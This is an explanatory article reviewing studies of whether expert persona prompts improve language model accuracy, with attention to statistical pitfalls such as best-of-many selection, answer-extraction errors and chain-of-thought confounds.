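This is the best evidence here that a source label can improve a base model's answers. It is also an exception to the downward pattern, since the trivia site helped more than the forum hurt. But I hesitate to credit the trivia site's reliability, because its address also signals that a quiz question and a short answer will follow, which is task location again. That would explain why suitable addresses added only half a point on average when the prompt already contained five worked examples. Comparing a good trivia site with a careless one would separate the two explanations, but Gao and colleagues didn't do this.

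Starting the prompt with a web address didn't change the standard model's accuracy. That model was trained on many of the same pages, but without the addresses in front, so it had learned little about which addresses go with correct answers. The address did affect the kind of text it wrote, since its free writing was less toxic when the prompt began with Wikipedia's address.

The benefit during training doesn't depend on the meaning of the addresses either. Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for every page from that site, and the model again averaged 56.7 percent. The model apparently benefited from knowing which pages belonged together. However, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) trained models on artificial languages and found that labels in training made them worse at inferring the hidden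 source from a short stretch of unlabeled text. When a label usually identifies the source, training does less to teach the model to infer it from the text.

### Why a claim of expertise is weak evidence

"I am an expert" is a label too, but a poor one, because anyone can write it. Bayes' rule shows how little it may be worth. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that 10 percent of the people writing about some medical question are experts. Suppose that 2 percent of the experts announce their expertise, and so do 1 percent of everyone else. Among those who make the announcement, the share of experts is

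(0.10 × 0.02) / (0.10 × 0.02 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 18 percent

which is better than 10, but most of the weight is still on people who aren't experts. Now suppose the prompt instead contains a paragraph that an expert is twenty times as likely to write as anyone else. The same calculation gives 69 percent. Codex fits this contrast, since an instruction to write correct code didn't cancel out the evidence of actual bugs.

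The wording of a typical persona prompt makes the problem worse. A sentence like "You are a world-class doctor" is more likely to appear in an advertisement, a role-playing game or a short story than at the start of a medical paper, and people can write any of these without knowing medicine.

The word "persona" blurs the difference between a document's author and a character in it. The author in the formula is the person who wrote the document. A novelist can make a character a brilliant physicist, but the dialogue will reflect the novelist's own understanding of physics. A base model that continues such a scene faithfully should therefore give the physicist confident, impressive lines with only a novelist's grasp of physics. The phrase "masterful French translator" risks the same problem because it sounds more like a storyteller describing a translator than like a translator at work.

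Even a perfect cue would not guarantee a correct answer, because P(answer | author, prompt) is the model's own estimate of what the author would write, and that estimate can be wrong. Lin and colleagues mention that GPT-3, asked for 1241 × 123, answered 14,812, when the product is 152,643. Certainty that the author was a professor of mathematics wouldn't help a model that had never learned to multiply numbers of that size in one step.

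A model's accuracy is limited by what it has learned, and it can be more accurate than any single author it learned from. Suppose every author answers a question correctly with a probability of 40 percent, and otherwise picks at random from ten wrong answers. An answer drawn at random from this mixture is right 40 percent of the time. But each wrong answer has a probability of only 6 percent, so software that always takes the most probable answer will be right every time and beat every author. An expert cue that raised the probability of the right answer from 40 to 70 percent would then change the model's probabilities but none of the software's answers.

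## What do controlled tests on chat-tuned models find?

A controlled test gives the same model the same questions with and without an expert persona, and checks the answers against a key. In the largest tests on chat-tuned models, the persona has usually changed average accuracy by less than a percentage point, in either direction. Accuracy has changed much more for particular models and tasks. Some of those larger changes are due to chance, some come from the wording of the prompt, and a few seem to be real effects of the persona.

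### The first large test

The final version (2024) of the study by Zheng and colleagues covers nine open models from four families: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. The models had to answer 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects with just an option number.

For six of the models, Zheng and colleagues estimated the effect of each of the 162 roles with a mixed-effects regression. In simplified form, it splits each score into three parts:

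accuracy = the model's usual level + the effect of the role + chance

The first part accounts for differences in ability between models, so the second part measures only how much a role raises or lowers accuracy on average, compared with no role.

None of the 162 roles raised accuracy significantly. Most made no significant difference, and some lowered it, such as "ecologist" on Mistral 7B. The two Qwen2.5 models in this analysis, with 7 and 72 billion parameters, didn't respond significantly to any role. If all 162 roles were useless, luck alone should still make about four of them look significantly better at the usual threshold. (They share one baseline, so they would tend to be lucky or unlucky together.)

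The test could still have missed a small gain. If a model gets 70 percent of 2,410 questions right, the standard error of its score is about 0.9 percentage points. Pooling several models reduces the error, but a benefit of a few tenths of a point would still be hard to detect.

Roles from the same field as the question did beat roles from other fields, by 0.4 points. But this compares, for example, a lawyer with a doctor on law questions, not a lawyer with no role. The fields were also loosely defined, with "lawyer" and "bailiff" as the law roles and "sheriff", "partisan" and "enthusiast" among the politics roles. Few users would pick a bailiff as a legal expert, so the figure may understate the advantage of a well-chosen expert over a badly chosen one.

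The models answered with only a number, so no persona could raise accuracy by prompting a longer chain of thought. This removes a confound from the comparison, but it also means the result may not apply to models that reason before they answer.

### Why picking the best persona misleads

Zheng and colleagues got a large gain in accuracy only when they picked, for each question, whichever role happened to produce the right answer. The same gain would appear if the personas did nothing except change the prompt's wording, so it doesn't show that the model has hidden skill which only the right expert can bring out.

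Suppose a model always gets 60 percent of the questions right, always gets 20 percent wrong, and guesses on the remaining 20 percent with a coin flip. Its average accuracy is 60 + 10 = 70 percent, with any persona or none. If we try two personas on every question and count the better result, the score rises to 60 + 15 = 75 percent, because at least one of two coin flips comes up right three times in four. With 162 personas, at least one will almost certainly be right on every coin-flip question, so the score is 80 percent, even though no persona has any skill that the others lack.

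A model that guessed at random on four-option questions would score 25 percent on average, but it would score almost 100 percent if only the best of 162 tries on each question counted.

The "coin flip" can occur even if a model answers the same prompt the same way every time. When two options are almost equally likely, changing a couple of words may switch the model's answer.

Showing that a persona adds real skill requires choosing it before seeing whether it works. Zheng and colleagues tested several ways of choosing. One method picked the role whose wording was most similar to the question. Another trained a classifier on 70 percent of the questions to predict which roles would succeed, then used it to choose roles for questions not used in training. Most methods did only slightly better than picking a role at random, and on Qwen2.5 they did worse. Chance alone would produce this result.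 So would real skill that followed a pattern too complicated to learn from about 1,700 questions, but nobody could use that skill without first finding the pattern.

### Do personas do more than rephrasing?

If a few changed words can flip borderline answers, then any persona will change some of them, whatever it describes. To control for this, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, had GPT-4 write 29 paraphrases of the persona "a helpful assistant". All 30 prompts mean the same thing, so differences in their results show how much wording alone matters. The study compared these prompts with 162 other personas (not the same 162 as in Zheng's study) on seven models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

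The paraphrases mostly scored close to the no-persona baseline, while scores for the other personas varied more on every model and question set. Chat-tuned models of that period therefore responded to the content of a persona, not only to a change in the prompt.

The largest gap between the best and worst personas was 38.56 points, on TruthfulQA with GPT-3.5. Luck contributes to this, because the range over 162 draws is typically about 30 percent wider than over 30, but it can't come close to explaining a gap of that size. The best persona was "asexual person" and the worst was "person with fascism ideology", so the gap has little to do with expertise. Refusals may account for part of it, because the models refused about a tenth of the prompts with the fascist persona across all models and tasks. The gap was much smaller for GPT-4, averaging 4.58 points over three question sets, compared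 with 20.77 for GPT-3.5.

Luz de Araujo and Roth also checked whether experts did well in their own fields. They ranked all 193 prompts, counting the paraphrases and the prompt without a persona, by average accuracy across models. On MMLU as a whole, the prompt without a persona came first. On narrower sets of questions, the ranks were as follows:

| Questions | No persona | Matching experts, average | Best matching expert |
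|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Computer science | 22 | 22.7 | 5 |
| Psychology | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Health | 1 | 58.6 | 4 |

The best expert beat the baseline in three of the four fields, but picking the best of several experts after seeing the scores benefits from luck again. The average expert beat the baseline only in psychology, where there was just one expert. Ranks also don't show the size of the differences, which can be tiny when 193 prompts have similar scores.

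### Experts fitted to the question

A user who wants help with a collision problem might tell the model it is an expert in elastic collisions rather than "a physicist". In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested such narrow expert personas on nine open models released in 2024, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They used 27 tasks with a total of 21,575 questions on facts, reasoning and mathematics.

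They began by defining what a persona ought to do. Write M(p) for a model's accuracy on a task with persona p, and M(∅) for its accuracy without one. Their first measure, *expertise advantage*, is

M(expert) − M(∅)

and it should be zero or more, since an expert shouldn't do worse than nobody in particular. *Robustness* uses personas with details that have no bearing on the task, such as a name or a favorite color. It is the lowest value of M(p) − M(∅) among them, and it should be zero.

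*Fidelity* measures whether personas that ought to be better really are. It compares the expected order of the personas with the observed order, using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

For example, three experts (broad, focused and niche) form three pairs. If two pairs are in the expected order and one is reversed, τ is 1/3. τ ranges from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for a perfect match.

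Some of the experts were static, so every question in a task got the same one, such as "an expert in biology". For the others, a Gemma 2 model generated three increasingly narrow descriptions for each question. For a problem about a colliding cart, these might be "an expert in physics", "an expert in classical mechanics" and "an expert in elastic collisions".

Depending on the model and the type of expert, the persona helped or made no significant difference on 78 to 100 percent of the tasks. Llama 3.1 70B with focused experts did best, improving on 37 percent of the tasks and getting significantly worse on none. Gemma 2 27B with niche experts got worse on 22 percent, twice as many as it improved on. When Luz de Araujo and colleagues pooled all the models and tasks in a regression, focused and niche experts improved performance significantly. Broad and static experts had small positive effects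 that could be due to chance.

The regressions also estimated the size of the fidelity effects. Each step up in education was worth 0.7 points, so the five steps from an uneducated person to one with a graduate degree were worth about 3.5 points. Each step toward a narrower specialty was worth 0.8 points, so the two steps from a broad expert to a niche one were worth 1.6 points. Each step closer to the field of the question was worth 0.2 points, so having an expert in exactly the right field instead of an unrelated one was worth only 0.4 points, the same as the advantage that Zheng and colleagues found for roles from the right field.

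These are the best results for expert personas in any of the broad tests, but the expert framing may not fully explain them. A model wrote each narrow persona after reading the question, so the persona can contain a hint. For example, "You are an expert in modular arithmetic" reveals which method to use. One task gave models a passage that contradicted well-known facts and asked them to answer from the passage. In the researchers' example for that task, the niche expert's job description includes an instruction for doing the task, which is to apply information from the text "even if it contradicts your prior knowledge". Testing a prompt that gave the same hint without an expert ("This is a problem about elastic collisions") would separate the effect of the hint from that of the expert framing.

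The models were much less robust than they should have been. An irrelevant name or color lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case, and significant effects appeared on 14 to 59 percent of the tasks, depending on the model.

Selection matters here too, because robustness counts only the worst score among twelve names or six colors. If the invented model that flips a coin on 20 percent of the questions took the smallest task, which had 200 questions, the lowest-scoring of twelve harmless names would land about 2.6 points below average. So luck can explain a drop of two or three points but not one of thirty. Formatting might explain some of the larger drops. The researchers' software searched each response for an answer in certain patterns, so a persona that changed the format could make a right answer count as wrong.

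Luz de Araujo and colleagues also tried telling the models to ignore irrelevant details. This brought the two largest models closer to the ideal, but the smaller models got worse.

### Tests on models released in 2026

The models discussed so far all date from 2024 or earlier, and none is a reasoning model. The most precise test on a 2026 model is in *Scientific Agents*, where Kassis (2026) tested Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on 4,488 questions from nine science tasks. Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that made the expert profiles used in the test, so an unfavorable result is more credible.

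The profiles are much longer than a typical persona prompt. The middle one runs to about 2,500 words on how someone in that profession works, which tools they use and which mistakes they watch for. Kassis compared the right profile for each question with four other system prompts, including "You are a helpful assistant" as the baseline. Subtracting his published differences gives these results:

| System prompt | Accuracy compared with the baseline |
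|---|---|
| One sentence naming the right profession | −0.1 points |
| Full profile of the right profession | −0.6 points |
| Full profile of an unrelated profession | −0.3 points |
| General guide to scientific rigor | +0.3 points |

The 95 percent interval for the full profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2 points, so on these tasks an average gain of even half a point is unlikely. The largest set of questions was hard enough to show a gain, since accuracy was 71.4 percent at baseline and 72.2 percent with the full profile.

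Kassis also found that many calls to the model on that same set failed for technical reasons, more often with the short baseline prompt. On the first attempt, the model answered 54.0 percent of the questions correctly with the baseline and 71.6 percent with the profile. An experimenter who marked the failed calls as wrong would have reported a 17.6-point gain from expertise, but the gain nearly vanished when Kassis sent the failed questions again. An unrelated profile prevented the failures about as well as the right one.

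In a separate test, the model worked on 60 bioinformatics problems as an agent that could run software. It solved 56.7 percent with the baseline prompt and 46.7 percent with the profile. The main reason seems to be that the system resent the long profile at every step, which used up the token limit sooner. Among the first-round attempts that finished in time, the success rates were 87.8 and 87.9 percent.

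Smaller reasoning models gave similar results. In *When a Kindergartener Solves Calculus*, Sarapat, Ruangtanusak and colleagues (2026) gave 1,568 school exam questions to models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and OLMo 3 families, both without a role and with six roles ranging from kindergartener to university teacher. Averaged over the roles, accuracy was 88.4 percent for Gemma, compared with 89.0 percent without a role. The figures were 91.5 and 91.6 for Qwen, and 85.3 and 85.9 for OLMo. Accuracy varied little between the six roles.

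The evidence on leading commercial models is thinner. Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026), in *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks, five times per persona. They had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which prevents researchers from choosing a favorable analysis afterwards. The personas were short biographies with no direct instructions about how to write code. The scores are the average share of automated checks that the code passed:

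| Persona | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Thorough engineer | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Minimalist engineer | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Research librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Neither engineer persona improved the code, but with baselines of 0.92 and 0.97 there was hardly any room to improve. Salomon and colleagues rightly say that their test couldn't have detected a gain.

The librarian's low score on Claude is easier to interpret, because some responses didn't attempt the task. In 55 of 60 responses, Claude pointed out in character that a librarian isn't a programmer, and 12 responses contained no code. If those 12 scored zero, the other 48 averaged about 0.84, and the missing code accounts for roughly three quarters of the drop. The right prompt raised GPT-3's scores by getting it to attempt the translation, whereas the librarian persona sometimes stopped Claude, a chat-tuned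 model, from attempting a task it would otherwise have attempted every time.

Many real requests don't have a single right answer. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected conversations in which people had given a chatbot a role, and made a second version of each request without the role. They ran both versions on eight models and had a Qwen3.5 model grade the responses. In its grades, the persona raised factual correctness by 4.5 points on GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 4.6 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. But when models from other companies regraded a sample, whether the persona appeared to help or hurt depended on the grader, so the grades don't establish whether it made the answers more accurate.

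Ji and colleagues also measured the effect of personas without relying on a grader, by adding constraints to the requests that an ordinary program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. With a persona, the share of responses that met all the constraints fell on every model, by between 17 points on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 30 on Llama 3.3 70B. The drop remained after they adjusted for answer length. These drops are much larger than the changes of less than a point that short role prompts made to accuracy in the tests by Kassis and by Sarapat and colleagues.

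### Small and uneven, but not zero

In the 2026 models tested on large question sets with answer keys, a short role prompt lowered scores by an average of 0.1 to 0.6 points, a difference that chance could easily produce. The 2024 models showed slightly more benefit, mainly when the expert role was matched to each question. Averages like these can hide larger effects in opposite directions.

Medical triage is the clearest case. In *The Persona Paradox*, Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) gave five medical models short case descriptions and had them choose between self-care, a routine appointment and emergency care. Telling the models that they were emergency physicians or nurses raised accuracy by about 20 points on emergency cases but lowered it by about 10 points on primary care cases. The overall improvement was modest, so testing only emergency cases would overstate the benefit. The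 persona may not have improved the models' medical judgment, because simply making them more likely to choose emergency care would also raise accuracy on emergencies and lower it elsewhere.

A persona can also improve results for reasons unrelated to expertise. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on 1,055 programming problems. The model solved 36.7 percent with a neutral prompt and 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more with each of 18 demographic personas. Because the gains were similar, the most likely cause is something the personas have in common, such as the extra text or its position in the prompt. An experimenter who had tried only an expert persona might well have credited the expertise, which is why Kassis's unrelated profiles are a useful control.

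The same persona prompts can also affect one model and barely affect another. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about the culture of the Igbo people of Nigeria, using ten personas from two Nigerian states. The personas included professors, but also teenagers and married women. On average, they raised accuracy by 10.4 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and by 1.6 points for GPT-4o mini. GPT-OSS 120B's accuracy changed by only 0.3 points, although every persona in the programming test had affected that model.

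Losses can be substantial too. Hu and colleagues report that an expert persona lowered a model's MMLU score from 71.6 to 68.0 percent. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports gains of up to 44 points from expert roles, far outside the range of the large tests above. Nobody has found a reliable way to predict whether a persona will help or hurt a new model on a new task, so a user who cares about accuracy has to test it on questions with known answers.

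## Why do some studies of chat-tuned models report large gains?

A persona prompt can raise a model's test score a lot without making the model more expert. It can get the model to reason before it answers, or change the form of the answer so that the scoring software can read it. Researchers can also get a high score by trying many persona prompts and reporting the best one. A 2023 study mostly illustrates the effect of reasoning first, and the study by Khan and colleagues that reported gains of up to 44 points probably illustrates the effects of answer format and of reporting only the best prompt.

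### Getting ChatGPT to show its work

Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*, tested a June 2023 version of ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) on twelve sets of reasoning questions. Before each question, they put an exchange in which the user gave ChatGPT a role, such as an excellent math teacher, and ChatGPT accepted it in a short reply. They sampled several such replies and used the one that seemed most in character for every question in the set.

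ChatGPT's largest gains came on three puzzles. It had to join the last letters of several names, work out whether a coin was still heads up after some people had flipped it and others hadn't, and track who ended up with which object after a series of swaps.

| Task | Question alone | With the role | With "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | 23.8% | 84.2% | 53.2% |
| Coin flip | 55.2% | 89.4% | 98.8% |
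| Shuffled objects | 38.7% | 67.7% | 73.5% |

The coin question has two possible answers and the object question has three, so without a role ChatGPT was barely better than guessing on either. These two tasks and the last-letter task were the only three on which it didn't write out a chain of thought unprompted. When it had to join the last letters of "Williams Reza Ashton Lillian", it immediately wrote "saznln". In the role of a teacher, it went through the names one by one and got the right answer, "sann". On average, the role added 41.2 points on these three tasks and 3.2 points on the other nine.

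Kong and colleagues conclude that the role implicitly triggers a chain of thought. This makes sense for a text predictor, because after a student asks a teacher for help, an explanation is a much more likely continuation than a bare answer.

But a role isn't necessary for this, since "Let's think step by step" mentions no role and did better on two of the three puzzles. The roles for those two weren't experts in any ordinary sense. For the coin puzzle, ChatGPT played the coin, one "that always clearly knows which side of your head is facing". For the shuffled objects, it played a recorder who would "fully record the whole process", which is close to an instruction to reason step by step.

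The role prompt beat "Let's think step by step" by 31 points on the last-letter task. However, the role prompt also described the task, and so did ChatGPT's reply to it. Without the reply, the score was 60.8 percent. When Kong and colleagues tried three bland replies that offered help but mentioned neither teaching nor letters, the score rose to between 69.4 and 75.6 percent. So roughly half of the reply's benefit came from having a polite exchange before the question, whatever it was about. The same prompt also produced smaller gains on other chat models, raising the last-letter score from 18.8 to 25.8 percent on Llama 2 70B and from 2.2 to 5.2 percent on Vicuna 33B.

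### Algebra is harder to explain

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra word problems with five options each, the teacher role raised ChatGPT's score from 53.5 to 63.8 percent. ChatGPT already wrote out its working without a role, and "Let's think step by step" added only 0.4 points. The role therefore can't have helped on this test simply by getting ChatGPT to reason, and Kong and colleagues believe that it made the reasoning better.

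In one example from SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems, Robin has 21 packages of gum and 45 packages of candy, with 9 pieces in each, and the question is how many pieces of candy Robin has. Without a role, ChatGPT counted the gum as well and answered 594. It made the same mistake when the prompt included "Let's think step by step". When given the role of a teacher, it ignored the gum and correctly answered 405.

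The gain on AQuA is less impressive as a count, because the test has only 254 questions and the role added 26 correct answers. With a prompt like the one most people would write, "From now on, you are a math teacher. Please answer the following question", ChatGPT scored 57.1 percent, or nine more correct answers than without a role. The rest of the gain came from calling the teacher excellent, adding a student, and letting ChatGPT reply. The last change, which added six correct answers, was one more sentence at the end of that reply, "Let's dive into the world of mathematics and explore its wonders together!" It is hard to see what a model could learn about algebra from that sentence. More likely, small changes in wording move the score by a few points, and the version the researchers recommend happens to have done best on these questions.

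They also compared eight roles:

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| Math teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| No role | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| Math rookie | 45.3% | 72.9% |

On AQuA, ChatGPT got one more question right as a mathematician than as a police officer or a farmer. On SVAMP, it did as well as a police officer as it did as a mathematician. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on giving it a role with special skill in mathematics, which suggests that the benefit came more from the conversational opening than from expertise. ChatGPT did do worse as a careless student or a rookie than with no role, but the prompts for those roles encouraged errors. The rookie's prompt included the words "you always make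 mistakes in math problems", so ChatGPT may have given some of those wrong answers because it was following instructions.

Much of the teacher's lead also disappears when ChatGPT answers each question ten times and the most common answer is used. When Kong and colleagues tested this, the AQuA score was 61.0 percent without a role, 65.0 with "Let's think step by step" and 68.1 with the teacher role. The teacher's lead over the step-by-step prompt fell from 9.9 points to 3.1, a difference of eight questions. Part of the original lead probably came from ChatGPT making fewer occasional mistakes, which voting also corrects.

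A replication of several prompting techniques, including an expert prompt, found hardly any benefit. For *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024), the researchers picked 750 reasoning questions by hand to avoid faulty ones and tested six models, including GPT-3.5. They had the models write the final answer after a fixed marker and checked the scoring by hand. The expert prompt raised accuracy by an average of 1 percent, a difference that luck alone would produce about one time in five. (The evidence for that prompt had come from GPT-4 judging which answers were better, not from an answer key.)

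"Let's think step by step" made no difference on average either. It lengthened GPT-4o's responses from 531 to 931 characters but barely changed their accuracy. Vaugrante and colleagues used a different expert prompt from the one in the ChatGPT study, and they didn't test the last-letter or coin puzzles, so their result doesn't contradict the largest gains of 2023. It does suggest that those gains depended on finding tasks where the model would otherwise answer without reasoning first.

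### A gain of 44 points

Khan and colleagues tested 20 models on seven sets of questions. Their prompt told the model that it was an expert in some field and should use that knowledge "to think step-by-step before answering". They compared this prompt with the question alone and with "Let's think step by step". The second comparison addresses the most obvious objection to the ChatGPT study.

Their largest gain came from Gemma3-12b, a small open model from Google. These are its scores on four of the sets, with the best of the preset roles in the last column:

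| Questions | Question alone | Step by step | Expert role |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 20.9% | 23.2% | 67.3% |
| RACE-h (high school reading) | 23.7% | 57.6% | 71.3% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 85.4% | 32.8% | 51.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 86.2% | 85.2% | 87.4% |

The 44-point gain on AQuA starts from almost exactly the 20 percent that random guessing would score. Yet the same model solved 86 percent of the GSM8K problems, which take two to eight steps of arithmetic. AQuA is harder, but a model this capable should still do better than random guessing.

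The OpenBookQA scores are just as strange, but here the added prompts lowered accuracy. Without a role, Gemma answered 85.4 percent of questions correctly. Adding "Let's think step by step" cut that to 32.8 percent, and the expert role cut it to 51.4 percent. Khan and colleagues suspect that step-by-step wording doesn't suit commonsense questions. That might explain a drop of a few points, but five extra words are very unlikely to have removed most of the model's knowledge of elementary science.

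A likely cause is the rule the scoring software uses to extract the model's choice from its response. The paper's description is a little unclear, but the software apparently looks for a cue such as "The answer is", and if it finds none, it scans for something of the right form, such as a capital letter from A to E. In a long response, it could easily pick the wrong letter. A sentence that begins with the word "A" might count as a choice of option A, and so might a remark that option A is too small. A model that solved every problem could therefore score near chance because of how it wrote its answers.

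Gemma's responses in the paper's illustration do change form with the role. Without one, it put the final letter inside a typesetting command that draws a box. With one, it wrote "The correct answer is" and then the option. (In that example the boxed answers really were wrong, so the software may well have scored them correctly.)

Another test by Khan and colleagues supports this explanation. They told the models which format to use for answers to MATH, a set of competition problems. Gemma then solved 86.1 percent of the algebra problems without a role and 86.6 percent with one. On intermediate algebra, its score still rose from 16.1 to 27.0 percent with a role. But 16 percent is surprisingly low next to 86 on ordinary algebra, and the software may still have failed to match some longer answers in mathematical notation.

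A side experiment with unsuitable roles shows a further sign of trouble. When told it was a poet, Gemma2-9b scored 3.9 percent on AQuA, far below what guessing would give. Being bad at algebra wouldn't by itself produce a score that low, so the software probably found no answer in many of the responses, and it counted those as wrong.

All this is an inference from the scores, and confirming it would require reading the responses. It would not be an unusual fault, though. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied five extraction rules to the responses of five reasoning models, and the models' ranking changed with the rule. One widely used rule tended to take the last capital letter in any text. In one example, a similar rule took the "C" from a unit of measurement.

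Jo and colleagues got better results by giving the model its own response and asking it to complete the line "Answer:". This raised Qwen3-32B's MMLU score from 82.1 percent, with the best of the rules, to 87.1 percent. The ChatGPT study used a similar second step to collect its answers, so this objection applies less strongly to its gains.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found a pattern much like Gemma's. They gave Gemma-2, an earlier model in the family, the same science questions in twelve differently worded templates, and its scores ranged from 25 to 90 percent. When another AI model judged whether each response agreed with the correct answer, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to half a point. The original scores came from the probabilities that Gemma-2 gave to each option, not from a search for letters, so the fault was different. But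 here too, the model's apparent knowledge had changed when only the wording did. On mathematics problems, where carefully written software could recognize equivalent answers, Hua and colleagues found little sensitivity to wording with either scoring method.

### Reporting the best of many prompts

In their main results, Khan and colleagues report only the best role prompt for each model and set of questions. They usually tried two roles on each open model and put the role before the question, after it, or on both sides, which makes six role prompts against two baselines.

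Suppose the roles have no effect, and all eight scores vary by chance, independently and by the same amount. Each prompt is then equally likely to come first, so a role prompt will win in

6 / (6 + 2) = 75 percent

of cases. Khan and colleagues report that roles beat the stronger baseline in about two-thirds of cases. In their tables, the preset roles did so in 85 of 140, or 61 percent.

The 61 percent result is compatible with the roles having no benefit or a small one. Useless roles would win between 33 and 75 percent of the time, depending on how similar the prompts are, because similar prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. If the six role prompts always got identical scores, they would amount to one prompt against two baselines and would win only a third of the time.

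Luck can explain gains of a few points, but not gains of dozens of points. On AQuA's 254 questions, a score of about 70 percent has a standard error of 2.9 points. If six prompts were equally good and their scores were independent, the best score would on average be 1.3 standard errors, or nearly 4 points, above the true level. The real figure should be lower because all the prompts are tested on the same questions.

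Results for GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from OpenAI, show how misleading the best score can be. Khan and colleagues tested all eight of their roles on it in three positions, making 24 role prompts. Their main table lists 78.0 percent on AQuA with a role, compared with 76.0 percent for the question alone. The 78.0 came from a physician role placed before the question, the only role prompt that beat the question alone. The same role placed after the question scored 52.4 percent, the lowest of the 24. The average was 66.9 percent, so a user who picked one of these prompts at random should expect to lose about 9 points instead of gaining the 2 points suggested by the main table.

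Which roles scored best doesn't suggest that expertise caused the gains either. On these algebra problems, the mathematician role never scored above 65.8 percent with GPT-4.1 nano. GPT-4o mini gained from most of the roles, averaging 73.4 percent over the 24 prompts compared with 69.3 for the better baseline, but the mathematician was the worst of its eight roles and a literacy specialist was the best. Khan and colleagues later tried a politician role on both models, and it scored slightly higher than the best expert. With the larger GPT-4.1, the literacy specialist again scored highest, at 82.7 percent, but its score dropped to 61.4 when the role appeared both before and after the question.

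This way of reporting also appears in research on other kinds of prompts. An earlier study claimed that emotional appeals such as "This is very important to my career" produced a relative improvement of 115 percent in performance. Vaugrante and colleagues noticed that this figure came from the best of eleven appeals. Using the original study's numbers, they calculated that the average appeal improved performance on the same group of tasks by 4.42 percent.

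Khan and colleagues have better evidence that the claimed level of skill matters. They took the best prompt for each of six models on three question sets and replaced the word "expert" with "amateur". The score fell in all 18 cases. Selection explains part of this, because they had chosen the original prompts for their high scores, and a prompt that scored high partly by luck will probably score lower after almost any change. Even replacing "expert" with "top", which means nearly the same, lowered the score in 16 of the 18 cases. But "amateur" scored lower than "top" every time, by about 2 percent on average. Selection can't explain that difference, because neither word was in the original prompts.

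So these models probably did respond to the stated level of skill. The effect is much smaller than 44 points, and it doesn't show that an expert persona is better than none. It fits the pattern in base models, where describing a bad author lowered accuracy more reliably than describing a good one raised it. The researchers ran no significance tests, and they advise against treating single-digit improvements on small sets as proof that a role prompt is better.

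### Which gains should disappear in reasoning models?

The gains on the last-letter, coin and shuffled-object puzzles should disappear once a model reasons by default. A role helped ChatGPT with these puzzles by getting it to write out its working, which a reasoning model does anyway. Some newer models may not even need to write out their working. *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that Gemma4-31B scored near the maximum on four of its tasks about the characters in words, whether its reasoning mode was on or off.

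The improvement on AQuA is less certain to disappear, because it came on top of reasoning that ChatGPT was already doing. But it should at least shrink, since reasoning models often check their work and try again, which ought to catch some of the mistakes that voting caught.

Gains that come from extraction or selection will persist even as models reason better. Extraction may become harder, since a longer response contains more stray letters and abandoned answers. A careless test of a reasoning model could still show that a persona "improves" accuracy by 20 points. Fixing the answer format in advance would guard against much of this.

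The limited direct evidence on reasoning models also suggests that assigning a role seldom helps. In the school exam test by Sarapat and colleagues, none of the three model families did better on average with a role than without one. Khan and colleagues argue that role prompts are worthwhile as a cheap alternative to reasoning models, but they tested no reasoning models and call combining the two "unexplored".

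Studies of other prompting techniques give some indirect support. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared older and newer models on programming tasks, using prompts with worked examples or instructions to reason. The newer GPT model gained less from these prompts than its predecessor, and sometimes lost accuracy. The newer Qwen model still gained substantially, so these prompts don't stop helping every model at the same time. The paper also describes an earlier comparison in which reasoning models often did as well with plain instructions as with elaborate ones.

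The trigger explanation is easy to test on a model with a switchable reasoning mode. A teacher role should help with the coin puzzle when reasoning is off and make no difference when it is on. The experimenter would have to check that the switch works, because the model may still write out its reasoning in the visible answer. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) measures this behavior in six models.

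## Is the default assistant already as accurate as the model can be?

The default assistant is not literally as accurate as the model can be. Even without a role, ChatGPT got more algebra problems right when it answered each one ten times and the most common answer counted. A narrower explanation worth testing is that chat tuning makes a competent, cooperative answerer the default, so an expert prompt assigns the model a character it is already writing as. If so, more reasoning or a vote might still improve the answers, but a change of character would not.

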